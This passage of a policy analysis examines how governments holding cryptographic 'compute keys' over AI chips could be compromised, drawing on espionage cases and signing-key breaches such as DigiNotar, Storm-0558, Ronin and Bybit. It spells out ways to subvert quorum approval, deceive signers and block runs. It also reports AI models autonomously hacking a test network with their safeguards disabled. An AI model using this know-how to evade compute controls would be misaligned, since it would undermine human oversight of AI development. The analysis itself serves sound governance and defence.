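The largest alleged leak of this kind also comes from Germany. In October 2026 police arrested August Hanning, president of the BND from 1998 to 2005, and a former aide whom prosecutors identify only as Manfred D. ABC News' *Germany's former intelligence chief faces espionage allegations* (2026) reports that the two men allegedly agreed in 2010, five years after Hanning left the service, that Manfred D. would keep supplying him with intelligence in exchange for payment. Manfred D. was chief of staff to several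 BND presidents from 2012. He allegedly handed over about 2,000 documents in the 12 years to June 2022, or roughly three a week.

Prosecutors have not named any foreign service. They say Hanning used the material in his private consulting work and wrote an analysis for an employee of a foreign intelligence service, though they have not been able to establish whether the analysis arrived. He also allegedly passed information to an employee of another service. YAC News' *Former German spy chief August Hanning arrested on suspicion of treason* (2026), which relays reporting by German broadcasters and newspapers, reports that some of the papers contained material the BND had received from allied services.

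B.T.'s *Tidligere tysk efterretningschef anholdt i spionagesag* (2026) reports that the suspicion against Hanning arose after police searched his home and offices in September 2025. By then the alleged arrangement was 15 years old, and deliveries had apparently stopped three years earlier. Manfred D. stayed in his post until March 2026. Neither man has been convicted. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Bundesgerichtshof* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Hanning held in October, and that the Federal Court of Justice ruled on his complaint in November and kept him in custody.

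If the allegations are true, Manfred D. could read secret material, as Delisle could, but he was much closer to the decision-making. A chief of staff sees what reaches the head of an agency. In a government that held a compute key, someone in that position might read the request for a signature, the experts' doubts about it and the draft reply. Such a person could also influence the decision by choosing which papers the agency head sees, but prosecutors have not accused Manfred D. of anything like that.

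### Staff who know the custodians' names

An adversary who wants to bribe or threaten a custodian must first find out who the custodian is. This kind of information leaked from South Korea's Defense Intelligence Command, which runs spies abroad. In August 2024, military prosecutors indicted a civilian employee for selling secrets that included the identities of undercover agents.

According to the prosecutors, the employee traveled to China in April 2017 for intelligence work, and people they suspect of working for Chinese intelligence detained and recruited him. He said they had threatened his family. From 2019 he took about 160 million won (some $120,000) in all and passed on at least 30 items as documents or voice messages. In January 2025 a military court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

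The discovery came about seven years after his detention in China and roughly five years after the first payment. The command told lawmakers that it learned of the leak around June 2024, when another intelligence agency notified it. South Korea's system therefore caught the man, though not through the office that employed him.

After the leak, the command recalled agents from abroad because it could no longer be sure which of them were safe. A government might similarly stop signing if it learned that an adversary had a list of its custodians, and replacing them could take weeks. Until then, the government would count toward the blocking set, even though nobody had accessed its key. An adversary could deliberately cause this by letting the government discover the leak at a convenient moment.

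A second case involving personnel is still unproven. On 10 November 2026, British police arrested US Army Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Tyner near Gloucester, England. He is suspected of obtaining or disclosing protected information and assisting a foreign intelligence service, according to Reuters' *UK arrests US Army member suspected of helping Russia* (2026). Tyner was assigned to NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, a headquarters that would command land forces in a crisis. According to Cook's *US soldier accused of spying for Russia* (2026), the corps supplies one of two pools of troops that NATO could send to the Baltic states or Poland if Russia attacked.

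According to *US officer accused of Russian spying is set to be charged* (WOKV, 2026), an Associated Press report, Tyner was a senior human resources officer, and an American official said no information had reached Russia. The Kremlin denied any connection with him. A NATO official told Miller and Cook that it was unclear what level of intelligence Tyner could see (*U.S. soldier accused of spying for Russia identified*, 2026).

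British authorities reportedly caught Tyner in a sting in which he unknowingly spoke with their representatives, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military takes custody over soldier arrested in UK for espionage*. If the sting was his first contact with supposed Russian agents, there may have been no period of undetected spying. Officials had expected Britain to charge him within days, but British police announced on 17 November that the US military had taken custody of him. The transfer took the place of a charge in Britain, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. military takes custody of officer suspected of spying for Russia* (2026).

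Human resources staff often know who holds which job, who is about to move and who has asked for leave because of trouble at home. In a compute-key system, they could not sign or refuse anything, but they would know enough to identify custodians and guess which of them are vulnerable.

### An intrusion with nobody to arrest

An adversary can sometimes get similar access without recruiting anyone. In August 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that hackers from China's military had gained deep and persistent access to Japan's classified defense networks. America's National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the intrusion in the autumn of 2020. General Paul Nakasone, the agency's director, flew to Tokyo with a White House official to warn the Japanese government. According to former American officials, the hackers were looking for military plans, capabilities and assessments of shortcomings.

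The *Post* reported that American officials found the hackers still in the networks in early 2021, despite the warning, and that by autumn they had new evidence of how serious the problem was. Japan was reluctant to let another country's military examine its systems. The two governments agreed that Japanese companies would look for weaknesses and an American team would review the results. After the report, Japan's government said it had not confirmed any leak of classified information.

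Nobody has published the date when the hackers first got in, so how long they went undetected is unknown. A spy's access normally ends on the day of arrest, but the end of an intrusion is harder to establish because defenders of a large network can rarely be certain that they have found every route back in.

The effect on a compute key would depend on how the government had connected it. If the key sat in a vault on offline equipment, the same intrusion would leak the discussion around each signature but would not reach the key. If officials sent signing requests through the compromised network, the hackers could delay or delete them, blocking a run until someone noticed or found another channel. They might also alter what the custodian saw, so that an honest official approved the wrong job. If the signing machine itself was on the network, the hackers might use the key at will.

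Walker, Simm and Delisle each had a job that limited what they could reach. An intruder in a network can move from one office's files to another's, so a single intrusion may give an attacker as much access as several spies. It can also compromise several allies at once, a common-cause failure, if they use the same software or connect their networks to coordinate votes. Japan has invested heavily in cyber defense since the intrusion, and in May 2025 its parliament passed a law allowing the authorities to disrupt attackers' servers, so the events of 2020 may be a poor guide to its security today.

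### The leading state's own losses

Any member, including the United States, can be the weak link. Walker, an American, caused what may be the worst loss of keys in the group. Two other American cases involved people whose job was to catch spies.

Aldrich Ames, a counterintelligence officer at the CIA, sold the names of its Soviet sources to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. The Soviet Union executed at least ten of those sources. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, with breaks, from 1979 until 2001. In the late 1980s his superiors assigned him to help study who might have betrayed the FBI's Soviet sources, some of whom he had betrayed himself. The FBI later spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only after buying material from a former Russian intelligence officer.

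The United States has also had vetting files stolen. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people. American officials attributed the theft to China. The files included the questionnaires in which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. They probably covered anyone the United States might have chosen as a key custodian at the time.

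A more recent rise in arrests could reflect more spying or more effort to find it. Cook reports that FBI Director Kash Patel counted 167 arrests on counterintelligence and espionage grounds in 21 months, an increase of 53 percent. The number of spies caught depends on detection as well as penetration, which is one reason a list of cases cannot by itself rank the allies.

The American losses mean that an adversary might well hold the host state's compute key before it approached any ally. Under a six-of-nine rule, it would then need five foreign signatures to start an illegitimate run, or three foreign refusals to block a legitimate one. Nothing in the American record suggests that Washington's chance of being compromised is much lower than the 2 percent a year assumed for the stronger keyholders in the earlier example.

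### How long the spies lasted and who noticed

The table compares the eight cases. The last column assumes that each person or intruder had the same access to a compute-key system that they had, or allegedly had, to the secrets they took.

| Case | Access | Time until discovery or arrest | How discovery came about | Use against a compute key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker, United States | Cipher keys, as a custodian | About 17 years | Tip from his former wife | Authorizing, or a short block |
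| Herman Simm, Estonia | Control over the protection of NATO secrets | About 13 years | Another official reported Simm's handler | Authorizing or blocking |
| Jeffrey Delisle, Canada | Shared Five Eyes intelligence | About 4.5 years | American tip | Leaking |
| Carsten Linke, Germany (as charged) | Signals intelligence, later staff security | About 3 months | Tip from an allied service | Leaking, with more possible later |
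| Intelligence command employee, South Korea | Agents' identities | About 7 years after recruitment | Notice from another agency | Leaking, which could cause a block |
| Defense networks, Japan | Classified military systems | Unknown | American warning | Leaking, or more if the signing system is connected |
| August Hanning, Germany (alleged) | Documents from the BND president's office, through an aide | About 15 years after the alleged agreement | Search of his home and offices | Leaking |
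| Brandon Tyner, United States (alleged) | Personnel work at a NATO headquarters | Not public | Reported sting | Leaking |

Only two of the eight, Walker and Simm, clearly had the kind of access that would yield a signature, and they also lasted the longest of the established cases. With so few cases, this could easily be chance. A plausible reason is that both men belonged to the group that protected the secrets, so they knew the checks and helped carry them out.

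The cases also differ in how many people took part. Delisle and the South Korean employee worked alone apart from their handlers. Linke and Hanning each allegedly had one partner. Walker's ring had four members, and a family member outside the ring exposed it. A larger ring can replace a member who retires, but it gives more people a reason to talk, as Whitworth's anonymous letters suggest.

Partners supplied the decisive tip in three of the six older cases (Delisle, Linke and Japan). According to public accounts, none of the offices that lost secrets in the six cases discovered the loss through its own routine checks. This is a problem for any compute-key system that relies on each keyholder to report a compromised key, because the keyholder may be the last to find out.

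Relying on partners to detect spies also has drawbacks. A service that has seen an ally's documents in Moscow may hesitate to warn that ally, because the warning could expose its source. Canada's intelligence service withheld its file on Delisle even from Canadian police. The United States, which would be the host state in most proposals, was the first to know in both the Delisle and the Japanese cases. If the host state is also the main judge of which keyholders are compromised, it could dismiss an inconvenient refusal as the work of a foreign spy, and the other allies might have no way to check.

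The time a spy goes undetected matters about as much as how often spies get in. If a compromise lasts D years on average before somebody ends it, and G years pass on average before the next one begins, then a keyholder is compromised for a share of the time equal to

D ÷ (D + G).

This example assumes 20 years between the end of one compromise and the start of the next, a number invented for illustration. If each compromise lasts five years, close to Delisle's time, the keyholder is compromised 20 percent of the time. If each lasts three months, as in the case against Linke, the share is 1.2 percent.

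Faster detection helps more when an adversary needs several keyholders at once. Suppose that all nine keyholders have the same record, that their compromises are independent, and that every compromise gives access to the key. Under a six-of-nine rule, an adversary needs four keyholders to block an action. The chance that at least four are compromised at a given moment is about 8.6 percent if compromises last five years, and about 1 in 360,000 if they last three months. Detecting spies 20 times faster therefore makes a block about 30,000 times less likely. The real benefit would be smaller, because most of the spies in the table could not have reached a key and one event can compromise several allies together.

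Like faster detection, replacing the keys on a schedule shortens a compromise, because a stolen copy becomes useless after the change even if nobody learns of the theft. A spy like Walker who left the service without an accomplice inside would lose his access at the next replacement. Scheduled replacement wouldn't stop an official in Simm's position, who would help choose the custodians of the new key.

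## How signing keys have been stolen, misused and lost

Most of the spies and hackers described so far took documents. Websites, email services and cryptocurrency exchanges already depend on signing keys, and some of those keys have been stolen, misused or lost. None of them controlled AI chips, and most belonged to companies, whose security may be worse than a government's. But investigators have published detailed reviews of several of these failures, which most espionage cases lack.

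An adversary can copy a compute key, get its rightful custodian to misuse it, destroy it, or cut it off from the chips. Copying and misuse help authorize an illegitimate run, while destroying a key or cutting it off helps block a legitimate one.

### Threats in Petrie's design

Petrie analyzes threats to the keys and communication links outside the chip and covers three of the four. Several of the countermeasures rely on hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key but are built never to release it.

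| What happens to the key | Effect on the chips | Countermeasures Petrie lists |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (key theft) | The thief can issue unlimited valid licenses | A quorum of independent parties, security modules, physical access controls, different keys for different batches of chips |
| Misuse by the rightful custodian | The chips accept licenses that the government would have refused | None, because the analysis omits this threat |
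| Destruction (key deletion) | If no copy of any key survives, the chips never work again | Encrypted backups in several places, security modules, physical access controls |
| Cutting off (network disruption) | The chips stop when their current licenses run out | Licenses that last for days, satellite links, carrying storage devices by hand |

Petrie treats the authorizer's decisions as outside the paper's scope, which is probably why the paper leaves out misuse. A quorum helps against a single corrupt custodian, but not against a mistake that all the custodians make together.

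Backups protect a key against deletion, but each one gives thieves another copy to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year and a 1 percent chance of being stolen. Keeping three copies instead of one cuts the chance of losing them all from 1 percent to one in a million, but raises the chance that a thief gets at least one from 1 percent to about 3 percent. Encrypting the backups makes a stolen copy less useful, but the government then has to guard the decryption key as well, and if it loses that key, all the backups become worthless.

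The main version of Petrie's design makes both theft and loss more serious because it builds the public keys permanently into the chip's circuits, where nobody can change them by accident or on purpose. A government therefore can't replace a stolen or lost compute key on chips already in use unless the manufacturer included spare public keys from the start. Replacing keys on a schedule, which would limit what a spy could do with a copy, also requires spares. Using different keys for different batches of chips confines the damage to one batch.

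### DigiNotar and the cost of withdrawing trust

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, signed files that let a web browser confirm a site is genuine. Browsers around the world accepted its signature, and the Dutch government used its certificates for many official services. In 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's keys to sign at least 531 false certificates.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), which the security company Fox-IT wrote for the Dutch interior ministry, gives the fullest account of the DigiNotar breach. The intruder got into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed one for Google's websites.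 Somebody used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran, until the certificate's contents appeared publicly on 28 August.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module in a highly secured room. The intruder didn't need to copy a key, because he controlled the servers connected to the module and could have it sign whatever he liked while the relevant key was active. Staff activated keys with smart cards, but DigiNotar had no records of when they had done so. One card had reportedly been in a vault the whole time. Logs from other servers showed that the system had been signing routine lists automatically, so at least some of the keys were active when nobody was using them.

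A compute key in a security module would have the same weakness if custodians left it active between signing rounds. The module would prevent an intruder from extracting the key, so the illegitimate signatures would stop once the government removed the intruder. But the government would also need to know what the intruder had signed. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not establish this at DigiNotar because the intruder there had tampered with the logs, which were on servers he controlled.

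DigiNotar ran eight certificate servers, and the intruder compromised every one. The servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, according to Fox-IT's interim report, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Nine governments could make a similar mistake if they rented space for their signing equipment from the same company, or if one contractor administered all of it.

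Because nobody could reliably tell DigiNotar's genuine certificates from forgeries, the Dutch government withdrew trust in all of them. The interior minister announced this at an emergency press conference in the middle of the night of 2 September, which van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, calls the start of the country's first digital disaster. The government said it could no longer guarantee the security of its own websites. Courts advised lawyers to use fax and paper mail, according to Fox News' *Massive hack attack forces Dutch return to paper and pencil*. Frantzen, writing for a computer security center, describes an official letter suggesting leniency for people who could not file their taxes on time. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

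Microsoft was about to release an update that would make Windows reject everything DigiNotar had signed. It delayed the update by a week, only in the Netherlands, at the explicit request of the Dutch government, which needed to replace its certificates first (Forstrom 2011, *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*). The government knew that an intruder had misused the keys, but to limit the disruption it preferred that its citizens' computers go on trusting some of them for another week.

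Keyholders would face a similar choice after discovering that one ally's compute key was compromised. They could let the chips keep accepting the key, which would leave the adversary with one signature, or have the chips reject it, which would leave the group with one fewer signer and stop the run if every ally must sign. They would be more tempted to delay rejecting the key if the run was valuable. Van der Meulen blames the scale of the Dutch disaster partly on the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage. A group of keyholders could at least agree in advance on who decides whether to reject a key and how quickly they must decide.

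### A Microsoft key that should have expired

In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers had a Microsoft key for signing login tokens, which show an email server that a user has already logged in. With the key, they could forge tokens.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts, published the official account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, in 2024. It lists 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims, in Britain as well as the United States. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

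Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced keys of this type by hand, and stopped doing so entirely in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic system warned staff that an old key was still active. Replacing keys is a standard defense against theft, but it can interrupt service, and Microsoft avoided that risk by accepting more exposure to theft. A government might make the same choice with a compute key if a botched replacement could halt a training run.

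The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked signatures let it open company and government accounts too. Any system that uses different keys for different powers could have a similar flaw. Aarne and Petrie, for example, would have governments sign both the rules that chips enforce and the licenses that keep chips running. If the checking circuit accepted one key in place of the other, a thief with the less protected key could use the power of the better protected one without the approvals required for the more important decision.

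The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft on 15 June, when the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day they saw several alerts from a rule the department had written to monitor access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The staff thus detected the hackers because they had read the email. The signatures looked valid, as signatures made with a copied key always do.

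An ally would have serious difficulty detecting that its compute key had been copied, because its own equipment would look normal. It would have to notice that chips somewhere were using licenses it had never issued. Those chips and their logs would be in the host state, which might itself have stolen the key.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. Two months later it admitted to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct it publicly until March 2024. When the board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen the key. A keyholder in that position could issue a new key but could not be sure that the same thief wouldn't steal it the same way.

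### Five of nine keys at Ronin

The closest existing parallel to a quorum of allies is in cryptocurrency, where groups of signers jointly control large sums. In March 2022, hackers stole about $620 million from Ronin, a network built for players of the online game *Axie Infinity*. Transfers out of the network needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

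Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to its review, the hackers got into its systems through an employee and took control of all four. The fifth validator they used belonged to a separate organization, the Axie DAO. In November 2021, when heavy traffic was straining the network, the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission, so in March the hackers could still use it from inside Sky Mavis. Nobody noticed the theft for six days.

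The thief needed signatures from five of the nine signers but could get them all by breaking into one company. Allied governments would be unlikely to give four keys to one member, as happened here, but they could easily let one member sign for another. A small ally might ask a larger one to host its signing equipment, or authorize it to sign during an emergency or a change of government, and the permission could outlast the reason for it. An adversary could then meet a six-of-nine approval rule with fewer than six break-ins.

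After the theft, Ronin raised its requirement to eight of nine signatures. This made transfers harder to forge but easier to block. Two missing signatures would now stop a transfer, so if the keys were distributed as before, the company that controlled four of them could block any transfer alone. Ronin also planned to add more validators, which would address this concentration of keys.

### What the signers at Bybit saw

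In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from an account belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, without stealing any keys. Several authorized people had to approve any transfer from the account, each using a separate hardware device that kept the key offline. They all approved what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own accounts, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the account.

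In forensic reviews, the security companies Sygnia and Verichains traced the deception to Safe, the outside company whose web software Bybit used to prepare and display transactions. The hackers had altered that software so that it showed the signers one transaction and sent another to their devices, which displayed it as technical data that was hard to interpret. The companies found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, and the FBI again blamed North Korea.

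This is misuse by rightful custodians, the threat missing from Petrie's analysis. All the signers were honest, and every key stayed with its rightful holder. Requiring more signatures would not have helped if the extra signers had looked at the same false display. A quorum protects against this kind of deception only if at least some signers get their information another way and refuse to sign when it doesn't match.

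Compute keys could be even more exposed. In Petrie's basic design, the custodian signs random numbers that carry no information about the job. An estimate in the paper assumes 1,000 security blocks on each chip, and each block needs its own license. A run on 16,000 chips, the number used for Llama 3, would then require signatures on 16 million random numbers in every round. No custodian could check that many by eye, so they would have to rely on software to confirm that the numbers came from the right chips and that the chips were doing the approved job. If nine governments used the same software, an adversary who altered it could get all nine to unknowingly sign for a run they had not approved.

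The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would help by letting governments approve a specific run, but people would still read the run's description on a screen.

### One supplier for many governments

For decades, more than 120 countries bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, to protect diplomatic and military messages. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly owned the company, and they had some of the machines designed so that their codebreakers could read the messages. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA continued until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported on it later that year.

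The CIA could have read a Crypto AG customer's messages even if the customer had vetted its custodians perfectly and never lost a key. The customers were independent of one another, and some were hostile to one another, but one supplier compromised a great many of them together. Those customers included Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all NATO members by 1982, and Japan and South Korea, both on Forethought's list of nine.

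For compute keys, the identity of the secret owners matters as much as the number of customers. If American companies supplied the allies' signing equipment, or the chip circuits that check signatures, the US government, as host, might be able to get around the restraint it had publicly accepted. Even if it never did so, the allies would have good reason to worry, since a key they cannot trust gives them no assurance.

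The design goals in Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) include having no backdoors for surveillance or control and letting third parties verify that the system works as claimed. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source so that each government can examine it. They also want rule changes to take effect only after enough specified parties approve them, so that a supplier could not alone alter a chip's behavior through an update.

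Petrie and Aarne consider new firmware on existing chips one of the fastest options to deploy, but acknowledge that auditors would find it harder to verify on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated processor. Governments in a hurry would therefore have to trust the manufacturer more. Building the system deep into new chips would make it harder to remove but would also complicate outside audits, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

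### Keys that owners lost or could not reach

Keys can also be lost without any adversary. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society whose members include many leading cryptographers, had to annul its election. Decrypting the result required key shares from all three trustees, and one trustee accidentally lost his, so nobody could recover the result. The association held the election again, this time requiring only two of the three shares.

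The unanimity requirement failed here because an expert made an ordinary mistake. The association could at least repeat the vote with new keys. If chips have permanent public keys and require every keyholder's signature, losing one compute key without a backup would permanently disable the chips.

A key can also be intact but inaccessible. In February 2020, the officials who look after the internet's root key postponed a signing ceremony for several days because the lock on a safe had failed and a locksmith had to drill it open. Internet users were unaffected because the signatures from the previous ceremony were still valid. Two months later, the pandemic stopped most of the officials from traveling. Some mailed their deposit-box keys to staff at the site, who then signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three.

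Signing far ahead kept the system running, but it also means that a forged or mistaken permission lasts longer. Three-day operating licenses for AI chips would leave much less time to recover from a broken lock or a severed cable. Petrie suggests carrying the data by hand in an emergency, and the volume looks manageable. A common type of elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, so 16 million of them would come to about one gigabyte for each keyholder, which fits on a memory stick. But the random numbers have to reach the keyholder before the licenses can travel back, which for New Zealand and a data center in the United States means two long flights within three days.

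### AI intruders and offline keys

All the intrusions above needed skilled people, but this may be changing. The UK government AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, without human help. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

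The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose designers had modeled likely threats and put the design through a security review. They had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network before April.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. But the test conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. According to the paper, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real keyholder would presumably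 have people watching for intruders, and the same attack might set off alarms there.

Zero Energy tested attacks through a network, so it does not show that an AI model can take a key from equipment with no network connection. Even a model that controlled every computer in a ministry could not read a key locked in an offline device. If the allies kept their keys offline, the result would be of little use in judging the risk of copying.

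This history is more informative about the systems around the key than about the key itself. Even an offline device has to receive requests and return licenses every few days, and officials would probably prepare those requests on ordinary computers. The keys at Bybit were also offline. An intruder in the connected systems could falsify what custodians see, delay a request until a license expires, or read the correspondence between allies. Systems described as offline are also not always offline. DigiNotar's certificate servers were in a physically protected room, but Fox-IT found strong signs that staff could reach them over the management network.

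A government with few skilled hackers has to choose which ally to attack. If each attempt cost close to $50, it could attack all nine at once and keep trying after each failure. It would then be more likely to find any weakness the allies' networks share in several of them at the same time. The 2 percent yearly chance of compromise assumed earlier for the stronger keyholders may be too low for the parts of the process that run on connected computers, though a laboratory test gives no basis for choosing a better figure.

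Attackers outside the laboratory do not yet seem to be using AI in such advanced ways. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that these attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, but did so faster, more persistently and at lower cost (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC urged organizations to reassess their resilience immediately after the Zero Energy result (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Familiar weaknesses can be enough to reach a signing key, as they were at DigiNotar, which had outdated software on its public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers that Fox-IT examined, and an easily guessed password.

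## Blocking a legitimate training run through one ally

An adversary needs valid signatures to authorize an illegitimate training run, but can block a legitimate one by keeping allies from signing. This doesn't require stealing a key or even knowing where an ally keeps it. If every ally must sign, one missing signature is enough to block the run. Under a six-of-nine rule, the adversary would have to repeat or combine the methods below until four signatures were missing.

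### How a signature goes missing

A custodian can miss the deadline for a round of licenses just by being slow. A bribed official could ask for one more document, report a fault in the equipment or call in sick, all of which honest officials also do. An adviser could cause the same delay without access to the key by persuading a minister to wait for a fuller briefing.

Destroying a key takes more access than delaying a signature, but often less than stealing the key. Many hardware security modules erase their keys when they detect tampering, so an attacker who can't extract a key may still be able to make the device wipe it. The government could restore the key from a backup, but would first want to know what had happened and whether the backup was safe.

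An adversary can threaten an ally's government into telling its custodian not to sign, without targeting the custodian or the key directly. It can also try to convince the other keyholders that a spy controls that ally's key, in which case they may suspend the key themselves.

The chips respond the same way each time because they detect only that a valid signature hasn't arrived. People have only a little more information. Governments would hold keys so that they could refuse, and Petrie and colleagues intend developers to lose permission, for example after breaking a rule, normally by not having their licenses renewed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar system of expiring licenses, would let the parties deny a renewal because of current risk levels, legal status or poor compliance with safety protocols. These are all matters of judgment, so a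 coerced government could cite any of them as its reason for refusing.

The other keyholders could ask for reasons, but an honest government and a coerced one could both say that they had worrying intelligence they could not share. The keyholders would learn more by asking what would change the refusing government's mind. An honest objection usually has some remedy, such as another safety test, so a government that keeps finding new objections after each remedy looks less sincere. Finding this out takes time, though, which gives the adversary the delay it wanted.

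Some people would regard one ally's power to stop everything as a benefit. Aarne and Petrie consider a version of their system that deliberately accepts this veto, so that AI development could proceed only if every major stakeholder consented, and they think the stakes might justify it. On this view, requiring allies to prove good faith before a refusal counts would remove much of the protection the keys are meant to provide.

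### Suspending a key on suspicion

Keyholders have good reason to act on weak evidence of a compromise, because a mistaken suspension causes a delay, but mistakenly carrying on might help an adversary authorize an illegitimate run. An adversary can exploit this caution by planting a false warning or publishing a real document stolen from another office of the same government.

Suppose, for illustration, that an ally has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. A convincing warning appears in half of the years with a real compromise, and in 5 percent of the years without one. The chance that a warning is correct is then

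(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05),

or about 17 percent. If the others suspended the key after every warning, five out of six suspensions would hit a sound key.

Under unanimity, a suspension stops the run unless the keyholders can change the rule to eight of eight. Under six of nine, the run continues, but if the remaining allies still require six signatures, three more losses will block a run, down from four before the suspension. If they lower the requirement to five of eight, blocking takes four losses again, but a rumor meant to block the run can then make forgery easier, because an adversary needs only five signatures to forge an approval.

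Suspicion did this kind of damage inside the CIA in the 1960s. After the Soviet defector Anatoliy Golitsyn warned that the KGB had penetrated the agency, its counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, spent years looking for the spy. He never found one, but the search stalled the careers of loyal officers and hampered the agency's work against the Soviet Union. Golitsyn was probably sincere, so the Soviets may not have planned any of this damage.

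### When the chips stop

How soon a missing signature matters depends on what is expiring. The table compares the three-day license from the earlier examples with Aarne and Petrie's example of rules that last three months. It assumes that the ally starts refusing to sign at a random moment.

| | Operating license | Set of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3 days | 3 months |
| Renewals during a ten-week run | About two dozen | None or one |
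| Average time from refusal to stop | 1.5 days | About six weeks |
| Who can prevent the stop | As many keyholders as the approval rule requires | A majority of approvers, by extending the existing rules |

A ten-week run that starts at a random point in a three-month period has about a 77 percent chance of crossing an expiry date. Aarne and Petrie suggest that firmware carrying the first versions of the rules might last only a month, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly. They also expect lifetimes to shorten again if AI starts to develop so fast that the rules need frequent revision, which means a refusal would take effect soonest when time mattered most.

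The majority extension protects only runs that the existing rules allow. If those rules cap the size of training runs, a single ally could block a larger run indefinitely by vetoing a higher cap, even though all the chips would keep working.

An operating license has no comparable extension. Its deadline varies even within Petrie's paper, where one calculation assumes two licenses a day for each security block and a variant without cryptography uses monthly licenses. Monthly licenses would give allies time to argue, but they would also let a run continue for weeks after the allies had turned against it.

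The host state could gain a little time by slowing its chips. Petrie's licenses, like the compute budgets in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, run down with the work a chip does rather than with time, so halving a chip's speed roughly doubles the life of its license. This would not work for Aarne and Petrie's rules, which an onboard clock would time. Petrie's allowance also resets to zero when a chip loses power, so a power cut during the dispute would stop the chips and erase whatever allowance they had left.

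Aarne and Petrie also describe a more aggressive use of refusal. An approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign any update for other parties' chips. Those chips would lock, while the approver could keep training on its own. This is one reason Aarne and Petrie want a majority to be able to extend the rules.

### What a stoppage costs

A blocked run doesn't have to start over, because developers regularly save the state of a model during training. The main harm is that expensive machines sit idle. The campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies computing power to OpenAI, is one of the better documented clusters of 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for it, and that the site's owners had raised $15 billion. The campus was due to be fully running by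 mid-2026, with 1.2 gigawatts of power.

This estimate spreads the chips' cost over four years and the site's cost over 15. It assumes the whole campus is idle, and leaves out interest, staff and electricity.

- The chips cost $10 billion a year and the site $1 billion, which together come to about $30 million a day.
- A one-week stoppage wastes about $210 million.
- A 30-day stoppage wastes about $900 million.

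If the chips last six years instead of four, the figures fall to about $150 million and $630 million. Electricity hardly affects the result, since the campus would use about $1.4 million worth a day at $50 a megawatt-hour. The kind of license matters more. Petrie and colleagues describe licenses that cover only very large training runs, which would let the chips serve users during the dispute and earn back part of the loss.

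Stoppages will cost more as clusters grow. Forethought projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If that money bought machines that lasted four years, a week's stoppage would waste about $4.8 billion.

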